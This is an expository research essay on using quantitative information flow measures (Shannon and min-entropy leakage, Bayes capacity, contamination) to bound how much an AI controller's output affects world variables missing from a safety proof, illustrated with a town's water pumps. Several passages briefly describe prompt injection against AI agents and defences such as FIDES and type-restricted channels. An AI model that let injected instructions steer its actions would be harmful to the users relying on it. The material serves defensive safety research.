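# Quantitative information flow as a measure of how much an AI output changes the world

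## What does it mean to measure influence in bits?

Quantitative information flow is a branch of computer security that measures, in bits, how much one variable reveals about another. It is usually applied to leaked secrets, such as how much a login program's running time reveals about the password. The same arithmetic can measure how much an AI system's output changes a variable in the world, such as the water pressure in a building. This influence is hardest to measure for variables that the system's safety requirements don't mention. The question is especially pressing for a family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI.

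### What a safety proof covers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of safety-critical AI should supply a quantitative safety guarantee, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants have to. Three components produce the guarantee. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a probability distribution over what happens next, or a set of distributions if the modellers cannot settle on one. The safety specification scores an AI's policy in a given world model from 0 to 1, for example by the probability that nobody is harmed. The verifier computes or bounds that score, ideally with a proof that others can check.

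The guarantee holds relative to the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the model need not be complete. Their definition requires it to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. If the specification concerns reservoir levels, the model has to represent reservoirs accurately. But if neither the specification nor the model includes a particular clinic, that clinic could lose its water and the guarantee would still hold.

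Two methods partly address errors in the model. The first includes the model's uncertainty in the safety guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this bound falls to about 37% after a thousand steps. The second method is to monitor the running system and switch to a trusted backup when observations stop fitting the model. Neither helps the clinic much, because a model can be right about everything it contains and still omit the clinic, which leaves the monitor with no prediction about the clinic to check.

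Such omissions seem likely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and calls them challenging to build. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, found that automatically translating plain-language requirements into logical specifications tends to produce well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning, which would make any proof built on them falsely reassuring.

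Dalrymple also launched a £59m research programme on guaranteed safety at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme has since changed course. ARIA (2025) dropped a strand that would have developed specialised machine learning, because it expected many of the needed capabilities to arrive soon anyway. The £18m set aside for that strand went into tools for formal modelling and proof, Ammann reports in the programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight cybersecurity projects share £22m, and a planned second round on physical systems was cancelled. Ammann still lists water operations as a possible application. The programme ends in late 2027.

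### A limit on influence of any kind

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) explains why a longer specification may never be long enough to rule out every harmful side effect. If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase that stands in the way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could still damage the electrical sockets, the walls or something else nobody thought of. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives the others no weight, so the robot will sacrifice any amount of them for a tiny gain on the task. One remedy the paper discusses is to penalise change to the environment in general, or to give the system a limited "budget" of impact.

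*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) works out several versions of this. In the most concrete one, the designers pick millions or billions of unrelated variables, including the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. For every combination of values, they compare its probability with the AI switched on and with it off, and they penalize the AI for the largest difference. The variables don't need to matter in themselves. The hope is that an AI can't do anything drastic, even something no designer foresaw, without disturbing some of them.

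Armstrong and Levinstein use probabilities because every action changes something, such as the positions of atoms. If an election is close enough, what one voter eats for breakfast can change the result. They do not want to count the breakfast as high impact, so they count only changes that someone could have predicted beforehand.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) splits any such scheme into three parts: a default world for comparison, a measure of the distance from it, and a model that predicts what an action will do. Amodei and colleagues warn that the distance may depend heavily on how one describes the world, since a spinning fan can be described as either a constant object or a constantly changing one. Bits are attractive here because calculating them requires only probabilities, not a distance between states, so it makes no difference whether an engineer records pressure in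 bars or in pounds per square inch. The drawback is that the calculation treats "slightly low" pressure and "none at all" as just two labels, which leaves open whether a small number of bits means little harm.

### Entropy, mutual information and channels

A probability distribution lists the values that a variable can take and gives each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Entropy measures how uncertain the distribution leaves us:

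H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

An outcome that is certain has zero bits of entropy, a fair coin flip has 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits. A tap that runs normally 98% of the time and weakly the other 2% has only 0.14 bits, because one can nearly always guess how it will run.

Mutual information is the average fall in the entropy of one variable when somebody learns the value of another:

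I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the average entropy that remains in Y once X is known. If X determines Y, no entropy remains and the mutual information equals H(Y). If X and Y are independent, the mutual information is zero. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so a device's output with four possible values shares at most 2 bits with any other variable.

The last piece is the channel, which for an AI system is a table with one row for each possible output and one column for each value of the affected variable. Each entry is the probability of the column's value when the row's output is imposed. One row is the baseline, which describes what happens if the AI gives no output, or gives an output that its designers have chosen to stand for doing nothing.

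Mutual information depends on both the channel and how often each output occurs. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) calls the mutual information at the actual frequencies "factual" influence, and the maximum over all possible frequencies "potential" influence. It favours factual influence because potential influence counts values that rarely or never occur. For a safety check, potential influence seems the better choice, since the worst output may well be one that the system has never yet chosen.

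### Imposed and observed outputs

The word "imposed" matters. Suppose that it rains on half of all days and that the forecast is right nine times in ten, on wet and dry days alike. An app recommends an umbrella whenever the forecast is rain. Someone who keeps a log will find rain on 90% of the days when the app recommended an umbrella and on 10% of the others. The mutual information between the advice and rain is 0.53 bits, more than half of the 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it will rain.

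If someone overrides the app and chooses its advice by tossing a coin, it rains half the time whether the advice is "take an umbrella" or "leave it at home". The two rows of the table are then identical and the mutual information is zero, which is correct because the app has no effect on the weather.

*Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus* (Raginsky, 2011) sets out the computer scientist Judea Pearl's general rule for imposing a value on a variable. The system is written as a sequence of equations, each of which computes one variable from earlier ones plus some noise. Imposing a value means deleting that variable's equation, substituting the chosen value wherever the variable appears, and leaving every other equation alone. Only variables downstream of the change can respond. Raginsky's example is a message that passes through an encoder, a noisy line and a decoder. Forcing the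 sender to send a different message changes the decoder's output, but forcing the decoder to print a fixed word has no effect on what the sender wrote. The mutual information between the sent and decoded messages is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which one is the cause.

Observation can also miss real influence. If a controller speeds up a pump exactly as much as demand requires, the pressure never changes, so there is no mutual information between pump speed and pressure in the log. But running the pump at its daytime speed at three in the morning, when hardly anyone is using water, may burst a pipe.

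Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani therefore defined information flow in 2008 as mutual information computed from imposed values. Without the background variables that the full version holds fixed, the formula in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) reduces to

I(A→Y) = Σₐ q(a) Σᵧ p(y|do(a)) log₂ [ p(y|do(a)) / p*(y) ]

where "do(a)" is Pearl's notation for imposing the output a, q(a) is the probability with which the experimenter picks it, and p*(y) is the average of the rows, weighted by q. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) adopts this measure and explains imposing as intervening in the system to set a variable's value.

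*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) argues that, because an intervention disturbs the system, it is unclear how far measures based on intervention describe the flow of information in the undisturbed system. This is a real concern for a biologist studying a working cell. It matters much less for a verifier deciding whether to release an output, because that decision depends on what would happen if the output were released.

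The two kinds of table agree when nothing that affects the outcome also affects the choice of output. Randomised experiments rely on this, and Armstrong and Levinstein in effect do too. They send the AI's "on" signal down a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it, and use the worlds where the signal is blocked as their baseline. They use ordinary conditional probabilities for simplicity, but note that counterfactual ones may be better for someone who cares about causal consequences. Both give the same result if the gas blocks the signal for reasons unconnected with anything else.

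### Choosing the baseline

Díaz (2023), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, gives a standard definition of a causal effect as a comparison between the distribution of outcomes under an imposed value and the distribution under a reference value. In a channel, this means comparing one row with a baseline row, so any claim about how much an output changed things depends on which row is the baseline.

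Naiff and Goel consider three possible baselines, and all of them have faults. If the baseline is the world as it was when the AI started, the AI has a reason to stop everyone else from changing anything. If it is the world in which the AI never acted, the AI has a reason to undo its own past effects, even after people have come to rely on them. If it is the world in which the AI stops acting from now on, a self-driving car entering a bend is compared with one that crashes. Amodei and colleagues make a similar point about a robot that lets go of a heavy box.

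The third candidate is the easiest to use for a single output, if the designers choose a null output that really is uneventful. Ammann's programme thesis includes a close equivalent, specifications that cap the probability of a harmful outcome relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual".

### A controller for a town's pumps

Dalrymple and colleagues name water supply among the infrastructure that guaranteed safe AI could protect. Suppose an AI controller picks one of four pump settings for a town each night. The verifier's world model contains the reservoir and the water mains. The specification requires the reservoir's level to stay between two marks and the pressure in the mains to stay under a limit, and the verifier has proved that all four settings comply.

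The model omits a clinic at the top of a hill, at the far end of a branch pipe. The omitted variable is the water pressure at the clinic, which can be normal, low or none. Setting a0, the baseline, leaves the pumps as they are. A harm function assigns each pressure value a number for how bad it is: 0 for normal, 1 for low (a nuisance) and 1,000 for none (a clinic without water). The expected harm of a setting is the sum, along its row, of each probability times the harm of that value.

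| Setting imposed | Normal (harm 0) | Low (harm 1) | None (harm 1,000) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 (baseline) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| a1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| a2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 100 |

Setting a1 may change a lot elsewhere in the network, but its row matches the baseline, so it has no effect on the clinic. Setting a2 creates a 50% chance of low pressure and raises the expected harm from 0.02 to 0.5. Setting a3 leaves the pressure normal on nine nights out of ten and cuts off the water on the tenth, so its expected harm is 5,000 times the baseline's. An engineer with a map of the whole network could fill in this table, but the verifier cannot, because its model does not include the clinic. It therefore passes a3 as readily as a0.

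## How did a measure of leaked secrets become a measure of influence?

Security researchers originally wanted to know how much an outsider can learn about a secret from what a program shows in public. Suppose a program holds a person's date of birth, the year is public, and the program prints only the month. If every day of the year is equally likely, the full date carries about 8.5 bits, and the printed month gives away about 3.6 of them. The general formula is

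leakage = I(secret input; public output | public input)

The part after the bar means the observer already knows the public input. The formula averages the mutual information at each value of that input. A program that only repeats a public question therefore leaks nothing.

This formula measures how much of one variable shows up in another, whether or not either is secret. A large value is bad when the first variable is secret and the second is public, because it means much of the secret has leaked. If the variables are instead labelled "untrusted" and "trusted", the same value measures how much of an untrustworthy person's input has reached a result that other people rely on.

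### Biba's duality

The swap of labels comes from military computing. Kenneth Biba wrote MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) for the US Air Force, which wanted a shared computer that could safely hold classified files. The existing rules gave every program and file a security level. A program could read files at or below its own level and write to files at or above it, so information could never move to a lower level.

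These rules protect secrets but do little against sabotage. Biba's example is a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs need to read it, so its security level has to be low. But military logistics depends on it in an emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. Because a single level can't meet both needs, Biba added a second label, the integrity level, which reflects how much damage false information could do, and reversed both rules. A program may read only files at or above its own integrity level and write only to files at or below it. Biba called this the "dual" of the secrecy policy.

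Integrity in this sense means that a system keeps performing as its creator intended. It does not guarantee that those intentions were sensible, much as the safety proofs of Dalrymple and colleagues hold only relative to a specification.

*SPA* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents, describes how developers now apply both sets of rules to these agents. The main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that labels every piece of data an agent handles. Once the agent has read an untrusted email, FIDES treats the agent's later decisions as untrusted too and blocks consequential actions, such as sending a message to an outside address. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo,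 a standard set of tests.

In one of Biba's variants, a program's integrity level similarly dropped to that of the least trusted file it had read. Biba disliked this because a program could lock itself out of files it needed. FIDES has the same problem and reduces it by hiding untrusted text from the agent unless the task requires it.

All these rules are yes-or-no. Applied strictly to the AI controller in the pump example, they would require its output to have no effect on the water pressure anywhere that matters. This is noninterference, a limit of zero bits, and no controller could run a pump under it. A usable rule has to allow some influence, so it needs a way to measure how much there is.

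### Contamination

Clarkson and Schneider's *Quantification of Integrity* (2010) applies Biba's swap to the leakage formula and calls the result contamination:

contamination = I(untrusted input; trusted output | trusted input)

Their smallest example is a program with two one-bit inputs, t from a trusted user and u from an attacker. The output is t xor u, which is 0 if the two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. Suppose both bits are fair coin flips. A user who knows only t has 1 bit of uncertainty about u. Once the user sees the output, they can work out u from t, so no uncertainty is left and the contamination is 1 bit.

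Without the condition, the mutual information between u and the output would fall to zero, because the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the attacker picks. But the attacker decides on every run whether the user's bit comes out intact or reversed.

The same thing could happen at the clinic if an engineer there sets a two-position valve by tossing a coin. Suppose the AI controller's output determines which position gives normal pressure and which gives low pressure. Both outputs then lead to normal pressure half the time, so their rows in the channel are identical and the controller seems to have no influence. If the engineer instead keeps the valve in one position, the measured influence is one full bit. A channel that averages over other people's actions can therefore hide real influence. The full version of Ay and Polani's information flow avoids this by holding those background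 variables fixed.

Adding up the contamination from several runs gives an upper limit on the total, because different runs can let through the same bits. Clarkson and Schneider consider a program that lets the user pick out certain bits of an untrusted number. If the user asks for the last bit and then for the last two, the separate runs contribute 1 bit and 2 bits, but the total is only 2, because the last bit has come through twice. The untrusted number stays the same throughout this example, whereas a controller that makes a fresh choice every night can add new bits every night.

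### Suppression

An attacker can also do damage by destroying information. Clarkson and Schneider call this suppression, and measure it as the uncertainty about the correct output that remains for somebody who has seen the actual one:

suppression = H(correct output | actual output)

Suppose a program should add up ten numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the programmer starts the count one place too late, the program leaves out the first number, and the total lacks exactly 1 bit of information about the correct answer. If the programmer stops one place too late, the program adds an eleventh number from whatever lies next in memory, where an attacker may have planted a random 0 or 1. This loses about 0.93 bits, slightly less than 1 because a total of 0 can arise in only one way and so still reveals the correct answer.

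Clarkson and Schneider show that contamination and suppression are separate kinds of damage, using three programs that are each supposed to copy the trusted bit t to the output. If all the inputs and the noise are fair coin flips, the results are as follows.

| Output of the program | Contamination | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| The pair (t, u) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| t xor random noise | 0 bits | 1 bit |
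| t xor u | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The pair contains t intact, alongside the attacker's bit u. A reader could ignore u, but contamination measures what is in the output, not what anyone does with it. The noisy program has no untrusted input, so it can't have any contamination, but its output is useless to a reader who wants to know t. The last program has both contamination and suppression. Its one output bit can carry 1 bit of each because contamination is calculated for an observer who already knows t, and suppression for one who is trying to learn it.

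Suppression has no useful counterpart for secrets. Swapping the labels back would measure how much a public output fails to reveal about the correct public output, which is unrelated to how well the program keeps a secret.

Some suppression would occur without any attacker, so Clarkson and Schneider subtract the least suppression an attacker can cause from the most. In one example, a program scrambles a two-bit message using two bits from the attacker and one random bit that it generates itself. An attacker who sends random bits destroys the whole message, a loss of 2 bits. If the attacker always sends the same two bits, only the program's random bit causes loss, and it destroys 1 bit. The attacker therefore controls 1 bit of the loss. Like the baseline row in the pump table, the subtraction separates what somebody did from what would have happened anyway.

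For an AI system, contamination more closely matches what a verifier wants to limit. But people may care just as much about suppression, which measures how far the AI's output drowns out the effect of their own decisions. The engineer at the clinic cannot see what the controller has chosen, and so no longer has any control over the pressure.

### Counting the values an input can force

James Newsome, Stephen McCamant and Dawn Song had measured influence a year earlier, in *Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence* (2009). They wanted to detect attacks that take over a running program. The processor keeps the address of its next instruction in the program counter, and an attacker who can set that address can make the program do almost anything. A common defence, taint analysis, marks all data from outside the program, tracks it as the program runs, and raises an alarm if any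 of it reaches the program counter.

But this also happens when a program is working as intended. A server may use the type of a request to choose which of several routines, all written by its programmers, to jump to. The outside data has then affected the program counter, and a yes-or-no mark can't distinguish this from a hijacking.

Newsome, McCamant and Song therefore define influence as

influence = log₂(number of different values that the untrusted input can force)

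They illustrate it with an if/else statement that sets a 32-bit variable to one of two constants, depending on the input. All 32 bits of the variable can change, so a method that checks each bit separately would report 32 bits of influence. But the variable can take only two values, so the input has only 1 bit of influence over it.

The formula log₂ N follows from mutual information. If the input completely determines the output, their mutual information equals the output's entropy. An attacker maximizes this entropy by choosing inputs so that all N reachable values are equally likely, which gives log₂ N. Clarkson and Schneider confirm that this result agrees with their contamination measure for a single run, provided that the program is deterministic and the attacker controls every input that isn't a fixed constant.

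To count the values, the method turns the program's calculation into a logical formula that links the input to the value of interest. It then uses a solver, a program that finds a solution to such a formula or proves that none exists. The solver finds one reachable value, then repeatedly searches for another it hasn't already found. If it soon proves that there are no more, the count is exact.

If there are too many reachable values to list, the solver finds the smallest and the largest. The width of that range gives an upper limit on how many there are, though many of the numbers inside it may be unreachable. The method then draws numbers at random from the range and checks each one with the solver. If half the sample from a range of a million is reachable, there are about 500,000 reachable values, or roughly 19 bits. When reachable values are too rare for sampling to work well, the method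 uses approximate model counting, which estimates the number of solutions to a formula without listing them.

On real programs, the measure distinguished actual attacks from false alarms from taint analysis. An attacker who can write any address into a 32-bit program counter has 32 bits of influence over it, whereas a request that can make a server jump to any of 16 routines has only 4 bits.

Newsome, McCamant and Song warn, however, that an attack may still be possible when the set of reachable values is small. For example, an attacker who can choose between just two addresses can succeed if one of them is useful.

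### Equal counts, unequal danger

Lacombe and Bardin (2025), in *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization*, built on this work to help developers decide which bugs to fix first, and found that the count can mislead in both directions. In their opening example, a program has two flaws that each let an attacker write too much data into a 256-byte block of memory. The attacker can choose among 40 sizes with either flaw, so the influence is 5.3 bits for both. With the first flaw, all the sizes are close to 2⁶⁴ bytes, and the program crashes. With the second, they range from 257 to 296 bytes, just enough to overwrite nearby data and take control of the program.

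Real bugs showed the same pattern. One let an attacker corrupt the address of a piece of code, and scored 0.97 out of 1 on the count. But a valid address on that system must begin with two zero bytes, and the attacker's data came from a text string, which can't contain zero bytes, so the attacker could produce almost any value except the useful ones. Another bug scored only 0.00001 but let the attacker choose any address that could work.

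Lacombe and Bardin instead weight each value by how dangerous it is and add up the weights of the reachable values, which the earlier method only counted. The weighted score agreed with a manual assessment for all 15 vulnerabilities in their comparison, while the plain count agreed for 7. The same two researchers made the manual assessments and chose the weights, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. They also say that finding good weights takes expert knowledge. But the examples don't depend on the weights, and they show that a count can't replace an assessment of danger.

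### When the untrusted input comes from an AI

To apply this method to the town's pumps, we treat the controller's output as the untrusted input and the pressure at the clinic as the trusted output. Much of the method still applies. The count covers every output the controller could give, so nobody has to know the controller's goal or how often it picks each setting. The count also covers outputs that someone might impose, not just those observed, because the solver works out what each input would do even if nobody has ever sent it.

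Some researchers already count this way where an AI agent connects to other software. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) places a filter between a language model and the programs it can call, and takes log₂ of the number of possible results as the upper limit on how many bits the model can leak per request. If the filter has 16 possible results, including refusal, a request can leak at most 4 bits. *GIF* (2026) returns to mutual information, measuring it between a model's output and small changes to one part of its input, to catch untrusted text that is steering privileged actions.

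*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) also restricts what can pass, but by type rather than by number of bits. An AI that reads untrusted data can send a second, more powerful AI only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values or a choice from a fixed list. A decimal number in the usual 64-bit format has far more possible values than a 32-bit program counter, but the design allows it because a number can't contain an injected command. A message with few bits can still have a large effect, since a choice between "open the valve" and "close the valve" could flood a street but carries only 1 bit.

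Newsome, McCamant and Song could rely on two things that are missing outside software. First, they had the program's code, which contains everything an input can do to the program counter. A verifier whose world model omits the clinic can't give the solver an equally complete description. Second, their programs were deterministic. In a water network, the pressure at the clinic would sometimes be normal and sometimes low even if the controller were stuck on the baseline setting a0. Counting the possible values would then give two values and 1 bit of influence, for a controller with no choice at all. The measure therefore has to take the probabilities into account.

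The most serious gap is not knowing which values are bad. For a program counter, engineers can list the addresses where the program is supposed to go and treat the rest as unsafe. They also had known attacks and known harmless inputs, so they could see where a cut-off belonged. Nobody has such a list for everything a town's water supply affects. The weights that Lacombe and Bardin propose require the same knowledge in more detail.

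There is also little reason to expect a threshold that works for software to work elsewhere. A hijacker typically needs to hit one particular address among billions, so a dangerous input tends to have many bits of influence. Harm in the physical world often doesn't require such precision. The pressure at the clinic has three possible values, so the controller's influence on it cannot exceed log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. That is well below the 4 bits of the harmless server request, yet setting a3 still cuts off the clinic's water one night in ten.

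## Which information measure answers which question about influence?

Counting reachable values overstates an AI's influence whenever noise alone can produce several of them. One way to avoid this is to ask how well someone who sees only the affected variable could tell which output the AI gave. Suppose someone picks one of the four pump settings at random and imposes it on the town. An engineer at the clinic, who knows the channel and how likely each setting was, reads the pressure gauge. If the reading never helps the engineer guess the setting, the controller has no influence on the pressure. If the controller is stuck on a0, the pressure still varies from night to night, but the reading doesn't help because the engineer already knows the setting.

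The AI's output replaces the secret, and the pressure replaces what a program prints. Security researchers score the engineer's success in several ways, and two of these scores can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders.

### Average uncertainty and a single guess

Shannon leakage, also called mutual information, is here the average fall in the engineer's uncertainty about the setting. If the four settings are equally likely, the pressure is normal on 84% of nights, low on 13.5% and zero on 2.5%, which gives an entropy of 0.734 bits. Noise accounts for 0.438 bits of this, the average entropy of the four rows. The Shannon leakage is the difference, 0.30 bits.

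Min-entropy leakage scores a single guess. Write q(a) for the probability of output a, and p(y|a) for the probability of the value y when somebody imposes a. Then

chance of a correct guess before the reading = maxₐ q(a)

chance of a correct guess after the reading = Σᵧ maxₐ q(a) p(y|a)

min-entropy leakage = log₂(chance after / chance before)

With four equally likely settings, the engineer starts with a 25% chance of guessing the right one. After a normal reading the best guess is a0 (or a1, which has the same row), after a low reading it is a2, and if there is no water it must be a3. These guesses are right with probability (0.98 + 0.50 + 0.10)/4, or 39.5%. The reading multiplies the chance of a correct guess by 1.58, so the min-entropy leakage is log₂ 1.58, or 0.66 bits.

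The computer scientist Geoffrey Smith proposed this measure in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) because Shannon leakage can be a badly misleading measure of how easy a secret is to guess. He compared programs that take a secret number and print something about it. For a 64-bit secret with every value equally likely, his formulas give the following results.

| What the program prints | Shannon leakage | Chance of guessing the secret | Min-entropy leakage |
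|---|---|---|---|
| The secret if it is a multiple of 8, otherwise 1 | 8.17 bits | 1 in 8 | 61 bits |
| The last 9 bits of the secret | 9 bits | 1 in 2⁵⁵ | 9 bits |
| All but the last 3 bits of the secret | 61 bits | 1 in 8 | 61 bits |

By Shannon leakage, a program that prints nine bits of a 64-bit secret is slightly worse than one that prints the whole secret only when it is a multiple of 8. But an attacker who sees the nine bits has almost no chance of guessing the other 55, while the second program reveals the entire secret in one run out of eight. Its Shannon leakage averages only 8.17 bits because each of the other runs reveals just 0.19.

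As Mestel (2019) points out in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, an average such as Shannon leakage suits an engineer who sends thousands of messages down a noisy line, but not an attacker who sees only one or a few outputs. The same problem arises when measuring influence. Suppose seven in eight of an AI's possible outputs leave some variable at its usual value, while each of the rest forces it to a different value of the AI's choosing. This AI would have lower Shannon leakage than one that always controls nine bits of the variable and never the rest. A verifier worried about a single disaster therefore has good reason to prefer the one-guess score.

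That score also has a weakness, shown in the last row of the table. A program that always prints all but three bits of the secret has the same min-entropy leakage as one that prints the whole secret one time in eight. Smith doubts that anyone can judge whether this is reasonable without knowing more about the attack. An attacker with several guesses would prefer the first program, which always prints 61 bits. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the second may be more dangerous, since the attacker can tell when they have the whole secret and avoid guessing otherwise. For an AI, the corresponding cases are occasional complete control and constant but nearly complete control, and a single number can't capture both.

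The two measures are often close on smaller examples. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2011) works through a login program that checks whether a two-bit password equals one particular value. If the four passwords are equally likely, the Shannon leakage is 2 − ¾ log₂ 3, or 0.81 bits. The min-entropy leakage is 1 bit, because the attacker's chance of guessing the password doubles from a quarter to a half. A program that prints the whole password leaks 2 bits by either measure.

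The gap between the two measures grows with the length of the password. One check of a 64-bit password has a Shannon leakage of practically zero, since the answer is nearly always "no". The min-entropy leakage is still 1 bit, because the check still doubles the attacker's tiny chance of success. An AI has the same channel as this login program if it has a vast number of possible outputs and exactly one of them opens a floodgate.

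### Why the AI's habits should not count

Both kinds of leakage depend on how often the AI gives each output. A security researcher can estimate how often people choose a given password, but a verifier will find it much harder to estimate how often an AI gives a given output, because that can change when the AI is retrained, faces an unfamiliar situation or receives an attacker's instructions.

Assuming that all outputs are equally likely can hide influence. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, explain why with the example of an agent that has 100 possible actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks uniformly, the Shannon leakage from its action to the next state is a little over 0.05 nats. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.) This makes the agent's choice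 seem to hardly matter, although the agent can bring about either state whenever it likes. If it instead takes the last action half the time, the leakage rises to 1 bit, or about 0.69 nats.

The problem gets worse over longer periods. In another example from Jung and colleagues, an agent chooses between two actions at every step, and many sequences of actions end in a state it can never leave. They convert the leakage into an effective number of choices. From one starting state, uniform averaging gives 2 choices over one step but only 1.14 over five, because most of the 32 possible sequences end in that inescapable state. The best mix of sequences gives 2 choices at every length they tried.

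Jung and colleagues therefore use the Shannon capacity, the largest Shannon leakage over all possible q. They call this capacity empowerment when the channel runs from an agent's actions to a later state of its surroundings. They want agents to seek states where empowerment is high, on the theory that having options is useful. A verifier can instead limit the same quantity.

Min-entropy leakage has a similar problem when one output is much more common than the others. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a cancer test that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 7% of healthy people. If one person in 125 has cancer, even someone who tests positive is more likely to be healthy, so "no cancer" is the best guess whatever the result. The min-entropy leakage is therefore zero, even though the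 test is informative. Yasuoka and Terauchi note that zero leakage is equivalent to noninterference, but their programs are deterministic and they give every possible input positive weight. The cancer test shows that a noisy channel with a skewed q can have zero min-entropy leakage and still have plenty of influence.

Bayes capacity, which Alvim and colleagues call min-capacity, is the largest min-entropy leakage over all q. It has a simple formula:

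Bayes capacity = log₂ Σᵧ maxₐ p(y|a)

The Bayes capacity equals the logarithm of the sum of the column maxima, the largest entries in each column of the channel. This follows from the formula for the chance of a correct guess after the reading. Each q(a) in that formula is at most maxₐ q(a), the chance of a correct guess before the reading. Replacing every q(a) with this maximum cannot decrease the sum, so the chance after is at most the chance before multiplied by the sum of the column maxima. The two sides are equal if the outputs are equally likely, because every q(a) is then already the maximum. For the cancer test, the column maxima are 0.90 and 0.93, so the Bayes capacity is log₂ 1.83, or 0.87 bits.

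For the pumps, the capacities compare with the leakages as follows.

| Measure | Four settings equally likely | a0 on 97% of nights, the others on 1% each | Largest over all q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | 0.30 bits | 0.02 bits | 0.35 bits (Shannon capacity) |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0.66 bits | 0.0015 bits | 0.66 bits (Bayes capacity) |

Both measures of leakage show almost no influence on the clinic when the controller nearly always leaves the pumps alone. The controller can still choose a3 tomorrow, though, and the capacities are the same however rarely it has chosen a3 before. The q that achieves the Shannon capacity assigns a probability of about 42% to a2, about 58% to a3 and zero to the baseline. Running a water supply this way would be unusual, but a capacity is meant to cover every possible q.

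Alvim and colleagues note that Bayes capacity is never smaller than Shannon capacity, so a limit on Bayes capacity also limits Shannon capacity. Bayes capacity is also easier to compute from a table, since Shannon capacity generally requires a search over q. Adding more settings with the same row as a0 changes neither capacity. Bayes capacity is zero only if all the rows are identical, because the column maxima add up to 1 in that case and to more than 1 otherwise.

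Capacity covers every habit of the AI, but the channel may also depend on what other people do, such as the engineer who sets the clinic's valve by tossing a coin. Mestel studies systems where the observer also makes choices, and proves that Bayes capacity is greatest when the observer makes one fixed choice. A verifier could therefore fill in a table for each valve position, compute the Bayes capacity of each table, and use the largest.

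### How this relates to counting values

In a deterministic system, every row of the channel has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A column's maximum is then 1 if some output can produce that value and 0 if none can. With N reachable values, the column maxima add up to N, so the Bayes capacity is log₂ N. Newsome, McCamant and Song used this formula for influence. It also gives the largest possible mutual information, which is the Shannon capacity.

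Smith called a closely related match between min-entropy leakage and Shannon capacity "curious" and suspected it was a coincidence, because it fails for programs that use randomness. It also fails for the pumps, which have a Shannon capacity of 0.35 bits and a Bayes capacity of 0.66 bits, while counting the three pressure values gives 1.6 bits.

Bayes capacity can be thought of as a count that weights each value by the highest probability the AI can give it. The controller can make normal pressure 98% likely, low pressure 50% likely and no water 10% likely, so these values count as 0.98, 0.50 and 0.10 instead of 1 each. For a controller stuck on a0, normal pressure counts as 0.98 and low pressure as 0.02. The total is 1 and its logarithm is zero, whereas the plain count gave this controller one bit.

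### Other ways to score a guess

So far the engineer has succeeded only by naming the exact setting in one try. They might instead want to narrow it down to two settings, or only to know whether it was a3. A gain function g(w, a) covers these cases by giving a score to each guess w when the true output is a. The engineer makes the guess with the highest expected score, before or after seeing the pressure:

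expected gain before = max over w of Σₐ q(a) g(w, a)

expected gain after = Σᵧ max over w of Σₐ q(a) p(y|a) g(w, a)

g-leakage = log₂(expected gain after / expected gain before)

If the gain is 1 for the exact output and 0 for anything else, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage. Suppose instead that the engineer may name two settings and scores 1 if either is right. With equally likely settings, seeing the pressure raises their chance of scoring from 50% to 64.5%, a g-leakage of 0.37 bits. If they only have to say whether the setting was a3, they start with a 75% chance by always answering "no". Seeing the pressure raises this only to 77.5%, a g-leakage of 0.05 bits, because a3 usually leaves the pressure normal.

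Nobody can list every question that an observer might ask about an AI's output, but for any q and any gain function without negative scores, the g-leakage is at most the Bayes capacity. Smith, Alvim and two other researchers proved this result, now known as the miracle theorem. In the pump example, seeing the clinic's pressure gauge multiplies anyone's expected score by at most 1.58 on average over the possible readings, if no score is negative. A single reading can increase the score by a larger factor. With four equally likely settings, a reading of no water shows that the setting must be a3, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 100%.

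The proof is short. Let mᵧ be the largest entry in column y. For any guess w,

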